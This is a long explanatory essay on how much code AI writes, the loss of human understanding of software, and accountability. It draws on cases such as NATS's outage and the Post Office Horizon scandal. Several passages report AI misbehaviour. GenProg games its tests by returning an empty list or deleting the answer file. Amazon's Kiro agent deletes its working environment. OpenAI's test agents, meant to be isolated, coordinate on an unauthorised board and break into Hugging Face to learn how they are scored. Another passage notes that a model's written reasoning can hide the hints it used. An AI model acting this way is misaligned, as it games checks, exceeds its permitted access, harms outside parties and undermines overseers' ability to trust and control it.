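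## Forecasts of growth, and the growth measured so far

In *Out of Control* (1994), Kevin Kelly forecast that engineers would evolve flight software that nobody would understand. An airline could never use such software under the rules for certifying it. Others have since made similar forecasts about other methods, and since 2024 companies have published figures for how much of their code AI writes.

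### Forecasts from the 1990s

Carver Mead, a pioneer in designing chips with very large numbers of circuits, was the most cautious forecaster. He told *Wired* in 1994 that neural networks learn from experience, which he called a different art from standard computing, but he did not expect them to take over "the entire world in five years" (Elon/Pew Predictions Database). He said that anyone challenging an established technology has to pick a task where the new one has a small advantage.

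Mead was right about the five years. In the late 1990s, neural networks from Bell Labs read perhaps a tenth of American cheques, a task nobody could write good rules for. People still wrote nearly all other software by hand. Mead did not say when networks would spread further.

Kelly based his forecast on the size of programs. The software that routed American long-distance calls had about two million lines, and three faulty lines had caused a series of outages in 1990. He expected programs of a hundred million lines soon and of billions later, which no team of engineers could keep running. Hillis's remedy was to have one population of programs learn to fly a plane while a second, like the parasites in his sorting experiment, tried to crash it. He said he would rather fly with the surviving program than with one he had written himself. Kelly pictured five million tangled strands, of which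 perhaps two million were needed, and predicted that the result would "work flawlessly".

Kelly also quoted David Ackley, a computer scientist who worked on artificial life. Ackley guessed that a very large program would one day spend 99% of its computing on watching and repairing itself and 1% on serving its users, who can't use it if it crashes.

Kelly was right about size, since Google's shared code had reached about two billion lines by 2015. But that code consisted of many separate programs, and about 25,000 developers maintained it by ordinary engineering, which Kelly had thought impossible.

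Nobody seems to have measured Ackley's percentage directly. Researchers at Facebook reported in 2020 that some of its services used as little as 18% of their computing for the task itself, but much of the rest went to moving, compressing and logging data, which is not self-repair. Ackley's guess fits writing software better than running it. In most of the workflows that translated Bun into Rust, one copy of Claude made a change and three others reviewed or corrected it.

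Hillis made a broader forecast in his 1998 book *The Pattern on the Stone*. He suggested that the greatest achievement of technology may be tools that let people "create more than we can understand". He was thinking of an artificial intelligence that would emerge from conditions set up by engineers. In his view, they should not expect to understand it by taking it apart, as they could with a machine designed in levels.

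Hillis gave no date, but his description fits today's language models well. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly said of the company's models that "we grow them more than we build them" (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2025).

### Jurvetson's black boxes

In *Technology Design or Evolution?* (MIT Technology Review, 2006), the venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson gave the name "subsystem inscrutability" to the problem that engineers may know how an evolutionary process works without knowing how its product works inside. He counted neural network training as such a process.

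Jurvetson drew on the physicist Stephen Wolfram, who argued that the only way to learn the outcome of some computations is to run every step. If evolution is like this, knowing the procedure does not help explain the product. Jurvetson concluded that engineers would know an evolved system only by its inputs and outputs. They could not improve its internals by ordinary design, or move a part of it into another evolved system without serious reverse-engineering.

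The first conclusion describes learned code well, but the last has proved wrong for neural networks. Since the mid-2010s engineers have routinely built new classifiers on top of the early layers of a network trained on another collection of photographs. They need to know the form of the layers' output, but not how the layers produce it. AlphaEvolve now uses a language model in place of random mutation, and so combines design and evolution, which Jurvetson also thought was hard to do.

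### The fifty-year forecast

According to a 2010 forecast, programming computers by evolution would be "not merely possible but indeed prevalent" in about fifty years. Mind Matters' *Can Computers Evolve to Program Themselves Without Programmers?* wrongly attributes the sentence to John Koza. Mind Matters took it from Yampolskiy (2018), a survey of evolutionary computing, where it appears immediately before a passage by Koza. Yampolskiy cites a paper by Michael Orlov and Moshe Sipper for the sentence, and Sipper's web page, *Darwinian Software Engineering*, gives the same two names and the date 2010.

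Koza's forecast is more modest. He calculated that if computing capacity kept doubling every 18 months, a search that took 80 hours would take about 48 minutes a decade later. He therefore expected people to use genetic programming more often, and for more complex designs.

Orlov and Sipper had more ambitious hopes because they had built FINCH, a system that evolves ordinary Java programs in their compiled form. FINCH starts from an existing program, which may be faulty or almost useless but contains suitable parts, such as a loop. In one test, the researchers gave it a noughts and crosses program with two variables, alpha and beta, swapped in a comparison. A programmer would have swapped them back, but FINCH put a minus sign in front of each, which has the same effect. The program then played without losing.

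The forecast runs until about 2060, so it is still open. In 2018 The Conversation asked in a headline where the self-programming machines were after 60 years of promises from evolutionary computing. Yampolskiy suggested that the method would be a product of advanced AI, not its cause. He thought a sufficiently intelligent system could supply the scoring rule. AI did revive the method, but by supplying better changes to the programs. Far more people use coding agents, which write the program directly.

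### Where the early forecasters went wrong

Kelly, Hillis and Jurvetson all expected engineers to rely on products whose inner workings they could not explain, and engineers now do so in translation, driving and weather forecasting. But the three expected too much of random variation and selection. Only Mead concentrated on learning from examples, and even he imagined it running on purpose-built chips. The networks that later spread ran instead as software on processors first made for computer games.

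Adversarial testing has done much better than evolved programs, and evolution has become a standard way to attack programs written by people. Hillis hoped that programmers would spend their time "making better parasites" instead of checking code. Many security teams now use fuzzers, programs that feed software altered inputs until it crashes. A common kind keeps the inputs that reach a new part of the program and alters them again, so the inputs evolve much as Hillis's parasites did. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects had helped find more than 50,000 bugs by 2025.

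Kelly's timing is harder to judge because he gave few dates. He wrote as if evolved software would come next once programs grew too large to test, but learned code did not spread widely until the 2010s, and aircraft makers still certify flight software that people designed.

Hillis's worst mistake was the word "flawlessly". *The artificial life lesson* describes GenProg, a system that repairs programs by evolution and keeps whichever version passes the most tests. When researchers used it on a sorting program, the tests checked only whether the output was in order. An empty list counts as being in order, so GenProg produced a program that returned one. Another experiment scored programs by how closely their output matched a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file. Hillis said that whatever survived his parasites would have been "tested ruthlessly", but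 that is true only for faults the parasites can detect.

Ackley did not share Kelly's confidence. He thought correctness was a property of small systems and that people would judge large ones by how well they survived surprises. Google's engineers work somewhat like this. They set a target below 100% for how often a service must respond, and they tolerate failures until the allowance runs out. But people design the services and decide on the allowance.

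### Forecasts about AI-written code

Recent forecasters have mostly predicted how much code AI will write, which is easier to check than whether anyone will understand it. On 10 March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He based this on models continuing to improve at their recent pace. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted, decide on the overall design and judge whether it was secure, until AI took over those tasks too.

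The first deadline passed in September 2025. Fortune (2026), which gives the period as six to nine months, judged that the forecast had largely come true at Anthropic, but cited only one product, the company's Claude Cowork. Moadel (2026) notes in *Elon Musk* that Anthropic reported Claude had written over 80% of its merged code by May 2026. On that measure, even the company best placed to fulfil the forecast may have been short of 90% eight months after the deadline. The forecast was clearly wrong for the industry as a whole.

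But Amodei was right that the share would rise extremely fast. Anthropic's June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* put the company's own share in the low single digits before February 2025, a month before he spoke. Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI in general had improved about as he expected, but that he was not sure he would have predicted "the specific direction of code".

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, made a longer-term forecast. In spring 2025 he told the podcast *20VC* that AI would generate 95% of all code within five years, because programmers would describe what they wanted in ordinary language. He expected people to keep doing the more interesting part of authorship. With more than three years left, AI's share of new code at several large companies is well on the way to 95%. If Scott meant all code in use, AI's share is much further from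 95%, because most of that code was written before coding agents existed.

In early 2026 Elon Musk predicted that by the end of the year people would not bother with coding, because "the AI will just create the binary directly". A binary is the list of machine instructions that a compiler normally produces from source code. Musk added that AI could make a much more efficient binary than any compiler, according to Ross in *Coding Doesn't Die. It Evolves*. He was speaking at a staff meeting of his company xAI, according to *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*.

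Programmers stopped reading their compilers' output long ago, but when a program fails, an engineer can still read the source. Without it, she would have only instructions and memory addresses, with no names or comments. Musk's is the only one of these recent forecasts in which code becomes hard to read as well as unread.

His claim about efficiency has some support for very short programs. In 2023 Google DeepMind's AlphaDev found faster sequences of machine instructions for sorting three to five items. But before adding them to a standard library, engineers translated them into source code that people could maintain.

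In autumn 2026 the coding agents in wide use still wrote source code and left a compiler to produce the binary, so Musk's forecast was almost certainly wrong about the timing. Compilers also check code for errors. If an agent wrote Bun's binary directly, for example, Sumner would lose the Rust compiler's check for memory errors. The agent would also have to write a separate binary for each combination of operating system and processor, whereas a compiler can produce them all from the same source code.

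### Company figures for AI-written code

All the figures in this table come from the companies.

| Date | Company | AI-written share | What the company counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Google | 50% | Characters accepted from AI suggestions, out of all characters accepted or typed |
| October 2024 | Google | Over 25% | New code that engineers then reviewed and accepted |
| April 2025 | Google | Over 30% | Submitted code that involved accepted AI suggestions |
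| April 2025 | Microsoft | 20–30% | Code in its repositories, as estimated by its chief executive |
| October 2025 | Google | Nearly 50% | Code that engineers then reviewed and accepted |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code that engineers then approved |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over 80% | Merged code written by Claude |

Google's reported share of AI-written code halved in the summer of 2024 because the June figure had left out code that engineers pasted from elsewhere. If an engineer types 300 characters, accepts 300 from the AI tool and pastes 600 from an older program, AI wrote 50% of her code by the June definition but only 25% of all the text she submits. Google hasn't explained exactly how it calculated the later figures, but they rise so steeply that changes in definition are unlikely to account for all of the growth.

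People can write more code even as AI's share of it rises. Moadel also reports that Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who merged 100 lines a day then would now merge 800. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of those, people wrote the other 160, which is more than before. Anyone who wants to read all the new code has eight times as much to read.

Outsiders can measure public code without relying on the companies. For *Who is using AI to code?* (2025), Simone Daniotti and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions on GitHub. They estimated that in December 2024 AI wrote about 30% of the functions from American contributors and about 12% of those from Chinese contributors. The classifier makes mistakes, and it can't be applied to private code. But 30% is far above the low single-digit percentage that Anthropic reports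 for its own code at about the same time, even though its staff had strong reasons to use AI. Presumably Anthropic did not count short suggestions that engineers accepted while typing, which the classifier may detect.

### Adoption and revenue

Most adoption figures count any person or company that uses a tool, however little. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 developers, 84% used AI tools or planned to, and about half of the professionals used them daily. Google's 2025 DORA survey of nearly 5,000 technology workers found that 90% used AI at work. Both surveys relied on volunteers, who may be keener on new tools than their colleagues.

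Microsoft said in July 2025 that 90% of the Fortune 100, the largest American companies by revenue, used its coding assistant GitHub Copilot. A company counts towards this figure regardless of how many of its engineers use the assistant.

Revenue is a better sign of how heavily people use the tools. Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) in November 2025, six months after its general release. By February 2026, Anthropic put it above $2.5 billion. Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, also passed $1 billion in November 2025. Larger totals usually include revenue from uses other than coding. For example, the $37 billion that Moadel gives for Microsoft's AI business covers far more than Copilot.

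Even revenue from coding alone is a poor measure of the amount of code. A supplier's revenue can multiply while its customers produce the same number of changes, if agents make more attempts or run more tests for each change. Spending per pull request rose steeply at the company that He and colleagues studied.

### Why these figures don't measure opacity

None of these figures measures whether anyone understands the code. Google's engineers approve the 75% that AI writes, but the share would be the same however closely they read the code. A bank that bans AI tools has an AI-written share of zero, but it may depend on a payment system whose programmers retired years ago.

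The shares also describe only new code, while companies run on all the code they have accumulated. Suppose a company has ten million lines and adds one million a year, 80% of them written by AI. After a year, AI has written about 7% of the total. If nobody understands three million of the older lines, those lines contribute far more to the company's opacity than the new ones, even if nobody has read any of the new code.

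Counting lines also gives the wrong weight to different kinds of code. Agents write many tests, and a mistake in a test usually does less harm than one in the program. The Bun port added over a million AI-written lines in one merge, but Sumner's team already knew the design. A few hundred easily understood lines that load a trained model and act on its output may decide who gets a loan, and the line count leaves out the model.

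The review rates in the previous section come closer to measuring understanding because they track whether a person approved a change, though people can approve a change without understanding it.

### What a direct measure would sample

A direct measure would sample the operations that software performs instead of counting its lines. An auditor could draw 200 operations from a company's records, such as payments, refused loans and password changes, giving consequential ones a higher chance of selection. For each operation, she would find the programs and models that handled it and pick one of them at random.

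The auditor then gives the engineer responsible for the component four hours to explain why it acted as it did in that case, predict what it will do with an input she has made up, and make a small change that passes tests he hasn't seen. He may use AI tools, as he would during an outage. Afterwards he has to answer questions without them, so that he can't pass off a model's explanation as his own.

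If he fails any of the three, the operation counts as having passed through an opaque component. With 60 failures out of 200, the auditor would estimate that 30% of consequential operations pass through one, give or take six percentage points or a little more. The exercise would take up to 800 staff hours and, at $100 an hour, cost up to $80,000, about a third of the cost of reading a million lines once.

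The auditor should report trained models separately, because nearly all of them would fail on the explanation, and those failures would hide any difference between kinds of source code. With a larger sample, she could compare AI-written components with human-written ones of similar size and age. Repeating the audit each year would show whether opacity is growing, and whether it is growing as fast as the share of code that AI writes.

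No company appears to have published such an audit. Suppliers have little reason to publish one, because a poor result would worry their customers, and customers would find a good result hard to compare while rivals publish nothing.

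## Failures, repairs and the loss of human understanding

Like that audit, a failure tests how well engineers understand their code, but it comes without notice and while customers are waiting. Engineers have to notice the problem, find its cause, repair it and keep it from happening again. Each step can take longer if they don't understand the code. How much longer depends partly on whether the code is old, newly changed with the help of AI, or learned from data.

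### A fault that seemed to go away

On 8 September 2026 controllers at London Area Control, who direct high-altitude flights over England and Wales, lost some of their live flight data. The data come from the National Airspace System, which stores flight plans and gives each aircraft the code that identifies it on radar. NATS, which runs most British air traffic control, blames a "legacy and previously unknown software defect" in its preliminary report (NATS, 2026).

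Airways Magazine's *NATS Traces September 8 UK Air Traffic Failure to Millisecond Software Defect* reports that at 10:00 the system received a valid manual request for a code. While the system was updating a value, a more urgent message arrived, so it paused the request, as it should. It then resumed the request incorrectly and corrupted the data. According to NATS, the urgent message would have done no harm if it had arrived one millisecond earlier or later.

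Programmers call this kind of fault a race condition. In a simplified example, not taken from NATS's software, one task finds that 4211 is the next free code for an aircraft. Before it can record the code as taken, a more urgent task interrupts it and assigns 4211 to another aircraft. When the first task resumes, it still uses 4211, so two aircraft end up with the same code. Each task works properly by itself, and the fault appears only when one interrupts the other at the wrong moment.

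Ordinary testing is a poor way to find such faults. Suppose urgent messages arrive at random, once a minute on average. The chance that one arrives during a given millisecond is about 1 in 60,000, so a tester who makes 10,000 requests has only a 15% chance of seeing the fault. An engineer who knows the code might find it sooner by asking what would happen if the program stopped between two particular lines.

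At 10:02 the link between the National Airspace System and London's own system dropped. Its designers had intended it to drop after a serious error in processing flight data, so the disconnection was a correct warning. The link came back after 45 seconds, and engineers found no hardware fault. Formosa Deportiva's *Flight chaos for hundreds of thousands was caused in millisecond by software error* says that by 10:06 they had reported that the system had apparently recovered, though they kept investigating. At 12:32 the link dropped again, and by 12:45 NATS was restricting flights. An engineer who understood the first warning would have had two and a half hours to deal with the corrupted data before the link dropped again.

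NATS restarted the system that afternoon and resumed full operations at 19:30. It handled 6,094 flights that day, though it had forecast about 8,000. The £33m figure in Infosecurity Magazine's *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m* comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses the cost of major computer incidents. The Centre found that almost all of the cost fell on airlines and other organisations, so NATS's own share of the loss, s in the cost model above, was very small.

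### Finding the cause in code that people can read

By the date of its report, eight days after the failure, NATS had traced the fault to a small section of code, and its supplier had written a permanent repair. The code was therefore only partly opaque. Nobody had predicted the fault, but engineers could explain and repair it once they knew where to look. Race conditions also occur in new code that its programmers understand thoroughly, so the outage is weak evidence that old code fails because people have forgotten how it works.

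Amazon's outages in early 2026 led to a dispute over what counts as a cause. In March the Financial Times reported that the company had called its retail engineers to a meeting about a series of failures. One, on 5 March, had left many shoppers unable to check out or see prices for nearly six hours. A briefing note for the meeting listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a contributing factor in the series. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved AI, and that AI had not written the faulty code in any of them. In the incident that did involve AI, an engineer had followed wrong advice that an AI tool had taken from an outdated internal wiki page.

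Both accounts could be accurate, because an engineer can make an AI-assisted change without using any AI-written code. Amazon's answer rules out AI-written code, which is the cause most readers probably had in mind. But the incident Amazon admits is a clear case of missing understanding, since an engineer who knew the system well would probably have recognised the advice as out of date. People followed outdated wiki pages long before AI, but an AI tool makes this mistake easier because its answer may not show how old the page is.

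A month earlier, the newspaper had reported a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 to a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and it had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working in. Amazon called this user error, because the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected. Here the two sides mostly agreed about what happened but disagreed about what to blame. To prevent a repeat, a company that blames permissions will tighten them, but it may not learn why the agent deleted the environment.

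### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

Investigators had to explain the behaviour of learned code after an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. From 11 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out.

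The investigators learned a great deal about what the agents had done. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported in August that some 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had supposedly isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

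This conclusion is uncertain because it depends on what the agents did and wrote, and a model's written reasoning can leave out things that influenced it. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers added hints to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned it only about a quarter of the time. The agents' messages to one another are better evidence than reasoning alone, because other agents acted on them, but the messages can also be incomplete.

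Even a reliable account of the agents' aim would not explain why training had produced models that would break into another company to achieve it. NATS could state exactly what would have prevented its fault. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack could rerun the evaluation with different instructions and count how often the agents attacked. The results would help OpenAI choose better instructions, but they would not show which parameters to change, and no established method can reliably show this for a model of this size. OpenAI could contain the agents without knowing which parameters to change, much as NATS could restart its system before anyone had found the fault.

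### Repairing one fault and preventing the next

Writing the repair probably took NATS less time than testing it and showing that it was safe. Until that was done, its engineers could not use the new code and relied on temporary measures. Engineers who understand a program well can tell which other functions a change might affect and test those most closely. If they are unsure, they have to test more widely, or leave the fault in place and work around it. Engineers who retrain a model such as Tesla's can hardly narrow their tests this way.

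Knowing the cause also helps engineers to prevent similar failures. NATS can now search for other places where an urgent message might interrupt an update halfway. It could not do this if its engineers knew only that a restart clears the problem. The investigators were still trying to find out whether something elsewhere in the system had made the fault more likely. Heidi Alexander, the transport secretary, wanted to know why nobody had found it earlier. According to CAPA's *UK NATS publishes report on Prestwick centre technical issue in Sep-2026*, the aviation regulator plans to finish its own review by 8 March 2027.

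Replacing an old system is the obvious remedy, but it can lose knowledge that exists only in the old code. FlyMag reports that NATS had recently completed a significant update to the flight data processor, and planned to move to an interim platform and later to a new system, iTEC SkyNex. The newcomer who deletes a leap-year clause as a mistake was an invented example, but a similar omission may have occurred at NATS.

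In August 2023 a flight plan that contained two different waypoints with the same name shut down another NATS system and its backup. Cyprus Mail's *UK air traffic control outage caused by ‘software defect’* (2026) puts the cost to airlines at £100 million. BTW Media reports that a substantial rewrite of the software in 2021 had left out a separate protection, and that more than 400,000 test flight plans did not reveal the problem. Nobody noticed the omission until June 2024. If this account is right, engineers had known for most of a year which flight plan caused the failure before they learned that an older version of the software had contained a safeguard.

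### How well developers know code they did not write

The National Airspace System became legacy code over many years, but a developer who works with AI may not understand her code even on the day she produces it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured this with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each wrote one short Java program alone and another with an AI chat model, and only read a description of a third. The tasks were small, such as calculating an invoice from the customer type and order size.

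The participants did not know that their understanding would be tested afterwards. The experimenter put four errors into each program they had produced, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and five into a prepared solution to the third task. The participants then had to find the errors without running the code.

| Code | Errors found | Time spent on the search | Adjusted time per error found |
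|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s | 32.5 s |
| Written with AI | 80.0% | 2 min 33 s | 41.6 s |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s | 87.2 s |

Participants needed 28% more time per error in the code they had written with AI than in their own, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. They knew the AI-assisted code much better than code they had never seen, so even a developer who delegates much of the writing learns something. Memory explains part of the gap. Participants said they had found 59% of the errors in their own code because they remembered the original, compared with 34% in the assisted code.

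Whether this loss matters depends on how often somebody returns to the code. With AI, participants took about ten minutes less to write a program but half a minute longer to search it for errors. At that rate, a developer would have to return to the code about 20 times to lose the time saved. But the experiment tested single functions in the same session, when participants still remembered a good deal. Three participants told Oertel and colleagues that they noticed little or no difference at this size but expected one in larger programs. Ten admitted that they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one of them called the result a problem for their "future self".

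Other experiments that Oertel and colleagues summarise had mixed results. In one, 54 students built a website with either a coding agent or a chatbot, and those who used the agent remembered much less about their code and could say less about its purpose. A chatbot user at least has to copy each piece of code into the program and see where it goes. A study of 21 people found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI, and in another, with 15, AI improved performance but not comprehension. These samples are too small to be conclusive, but the result for coding agents is worrying because companies increasingly rely on such agents.

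### Habits that build comprehension debt

*Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects* (Ahmad, 2026) traces how the gaps accumulate over a project, which an experiment of an hour or two cannot show. It draws on 621 diary entries by 207 undergraduates at Karlstad University in Sweden. For eight weeks the students worked in teams of four to six on an app with features such as mood tracking and step counting, and they could use any AI tools they liked.

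In the simplest case, students built up comprehension debt by pasting in working code without learning why it worked. When the feature had to change in a later two-week stage of the project, one student found it hard to understand even the simplest syntax of the programming language. Others gave the AI tool an isolated function or error message and got back code that did not fit the rest of the app. They had to adapt it, which required the understanding they had hoped to do without.

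Students who kept relying on AI also read less documentation and worked through fewer errors on their own, which left them less prepared to notice when the AI was wrong. Ahmad describes a loop in which people turn to AI because they lack knowledge, and so don't acquire the knowledge they need to check its answers. He argues that telling students to verify the output is not enough, because verification is itself a skill.

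The same tools helped students who used them differently. Some asked them to explain code they did not understand, and one student rewrote AI-generated code and made sure to understand it before using it.

Diaries show how comprehension debt can arise, but they are poor evidence of how much of it AI causes. Ahmad did not test the students' understanding or compare them with teams that worked without AI, and beginners often struggle to change their own code even without it. His distinction between comprehension debt, which is a gap in the team's knowledge, and technical debt, which consists of shortcuts in the code that make later changes harder, is more generally useful. A programmer or a checking tool can find technical debt by examining the code, but comprehension debt can grow while the code is tidy and every test passes.

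Practitioners describe similar problems. Oertel and colleagues cite a focus group by van Heesch and colleagues, whose 22 participants saw the main risk as accepting responsibility for parts of a system they did not fully understand. They also cite a review by Tavantzis and colleagues of grey literature (material published outside academic journals), in which practitioners report harder debugging, knowledge scattered across a team and lower productivity. Such reports cannot show how common a problem is, because people who have had it are more likely to write about it.

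### Losing the skill as well as the knowledge

The members of van Heesch's focus group distinguished comprehension debt from loss of skill. A good engineer who does not know a program can study it, but an engineer who has lost the skill, or never acquired it, will struggle with any program.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI affects the learning of a new skill in a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026. They recruited 52 mostly junior software engineers who used Python regularly but did not know Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All completed two tasks with Trio, half of them with an AI assistant, and then took a quiz on what they had just used. The group with AI scored 50% on average and the group without it 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner,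 a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

The engineers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them alone, which probably taught them how the library behaves. Among those with AI, engineers who let the assistant write or debug most of the code typically scored below 40% on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, scored 65% or more. These subgroups were small, and the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones may have learned more regardless. They took the quiz immediately afterwards, and nobody knows whether the gap would have lasted. Anthropic had no commercial reason to want this finding.

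Shen and Tamkin studied people who were learning something new. The best-known evidence on whether experts lose a skill they already have comes from medicine. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The study covered only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the system was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after.

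The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so a real drop of six percentage points within three months would be alarming. But this was not a randomised trial of exposure to AI. The centres also carried out many more examinations in the later period, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas. In examinations with AI during those months, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, also below the earlier rate. Unless AI made the doctors worse even while they were using it, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed. The study justifies a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that programmers would lose skill in a similar way.

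In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, described how automation takes over routine work and leaves people the rare cases it can't handle. These are the hardest cases, and people now face them with less practice. Some industries schedule practice, as airlines do when they send pilots to simulators, but few software companies seem to do anything similar.

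### Intellectual debt

Comprehension debt concerns a team and its code. In 2019 the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain described a wider version, which he called intellectual debt, in *The New Yorker*. A society takes on this debt whenever it starts to use an answer it cannot yet explain, and the debt ends if somebody later finds the explanation.

Zittrain's main example was aspirin, which Alex John London also used in his defence of unexplained treatments. A chemist at Bayer made it in a stable form in 1897, and according to Zittrain nobody could explain how it worked until 1995. The date depends on what counts as an explanation. John Vane showed in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever, and later work on the structure of the enzyme that makes them showed how. Either way, the explanation came more than 70 years after Bayer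 made the drug, and few people would say that doctors should have waited for it.

Zittrain did not think so either. He worried that unexplained answers accumulate and affect one another. Someone who knows how two drugs work can often predict what they will do together. Aspirin and warfarin, for example, hinder clotting in different ways, so a pharmacologist would expect a patient who takes both to bleed more easily. If nobody knows how the drugs work, the only way to find out is to test the combination. Twenty unexplained drugs form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, while a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

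Zittrain argued that trained models make this problem worse because they produce many answers without explanations, and one model's output can become another's input. A company can also usually connect two models without asking anyone, whereas a drug has to pass trials before doctors can prescribe it.

His example of such an interaction was a used book about the genetics of flies, which two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268. From a starting price of $100, about 52 rounds would bring the book to $23.7 million, roughly the peak of the higher price.

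The example supports only part of his argument. Each pricing rule is a single multiplication, which its owner presumably understood. The trouble came from a combination that neither seller had considered, just as the NATS fault arose from two tasks that were harmless separately. Interactions can therefore surprise people who understand every part. But anyone who saw both pricing rules could predict the result in a minute and prevent it by setting a maximum price. With two trained models, they would have to run the models together and could not be sure that they had tried the inputs that matter.

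### Things that few people understand, and things that nobody does

A common reply to such worries is that societies have always depended on things few people understand. The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead wrote in 1911 that civilisation advances by increasing the number of important operations people can perform without thinking about them. Leonard Read, an American advocate of free markets, went further in his 1958 essay *I, Pencil*. Pencils are cheap and reliable, yet he claimed that nobody on earth knows how to make one, because no one person can fell the cedar, mine the graphite and mix the lacquer.

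Read's example of the pencil shows that nobody has to understand the whole of something. But if the lacquer starts to peel, the factory can ask someone who understands lacquer. This works as long as someone understands each part and somebody knows how each part depends on the others. Most software has worked the same way. It differs from the pencil when nobody can explain one of its parts, whether that is a trained model or a program whose authors have left.

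Defenders of the reply can point out that people have long relied on things nobody understood. Bakers used yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew it was alive, and doctors used aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. These cases turned out well largely because people had a long time to learn from experience. An aspirin molecule today is the same as one from 1900, so every patient who has taken it adds to what doctors know about how it will affect the next. Software rarely stays the same for that long. Bun released a new version two weeks after its first stable Rust version, and AI companies replace their leading models within months. A good record for one version is therefore only moderate evidence about the next.

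The difference between a few people understanding a system and nobody understanding it is clearest when the system fails. In the 2023 failure, NATS's own engineers could not find the cause, and they asked the system's manufacturer for help only after more than four hours. The manufacturer's staff could read detailed records that led them to the flight plan. A few people understood the system well enough to find the cause, and the delay came from reaching them. If a company goes from ten experts to one, this delay gets longer and the risk of having no expert left grows, but colleagues can still ask the remaining expert for help.

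If the last expert leaves, the remaining staff have to recover the knowledge through research, and nobody can say how long that will take. In the 2000s, the American agency responsible for nuclear warheads tried to resume production of a secret material known as Fogbank. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who knew the process had retired or left. The staff reconstructed the old process, but the new product did not work at first. They eventually found that one of the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern purification was removing. The loss of knowledge delayed the warhead programme by more than a year and cost some $69 million. The original workers had not known about the impurity either, so although they could make the material, they could not have explained why their method worked.

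When a system fails, having nobody who understands it is different in kind from having a few people who do, but the loss of understanding is sometimes reversible. Nobody knew about the NATS fault on 8 September, and eight days later several people could explain it, because they could read the code. A company that has shipped unread code can still pay engineers to study it. No amount of money can yet buy a comparable explanation of a trained model, so the lack of understanding is more lasting.

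## Who answers for a decision nobody can explain

NATS could explain the fault within eight days of the failure on 8 September 2026 because people could read the code. People whom a bank has refused, or whom a prosecutor has charged because of a computer record, usually have no access to the code. Their options depend on who has to give them reasons and who bears the loss if nobody can.

Officials and judges give reasons partly so that other people can check their decisions. If a council tells a man that it refused him a parking permit because he lives outside the zone, he can show that it has the wrong address or that the rule exempts carers. Without the reason, he would have to guess what to argue, and a judge on appeal would not know what to examine.

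The reasons people give aren't always the real ones. A loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent may write "income too low". But a lawyer can question her and compare the refusal with her other decisions, which is harder to do with a program.

Courts can sometimes decide who pays for harm without knowing why it happened. In many American states, a dog's owner has to pay for a bite even if nobody can say why the dog bit, so the loss falls on the person who chose to keep the dog. The Post Office scandal shows what can happen when a rule puts the loss on the person least able to find out what went wrong.

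### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

From 1999 the Post Office equipped its branches with Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu. Subpostmasters, who ran most branches as self-employed agents, had to cover losses they were responsible for. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting.

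Horizon could report a shortfall when no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster serving Dalmellington, in Scotland, recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, the subpostmaster pressed Enter several more times, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records then showed that the branch had received £32,000 instead of £8,000, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

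English courts presumed that a computer had been working properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) paraphrases the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. Until 2000, by contrast, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had allowed a court to admit a computer's statement only if the party relying on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the statement.

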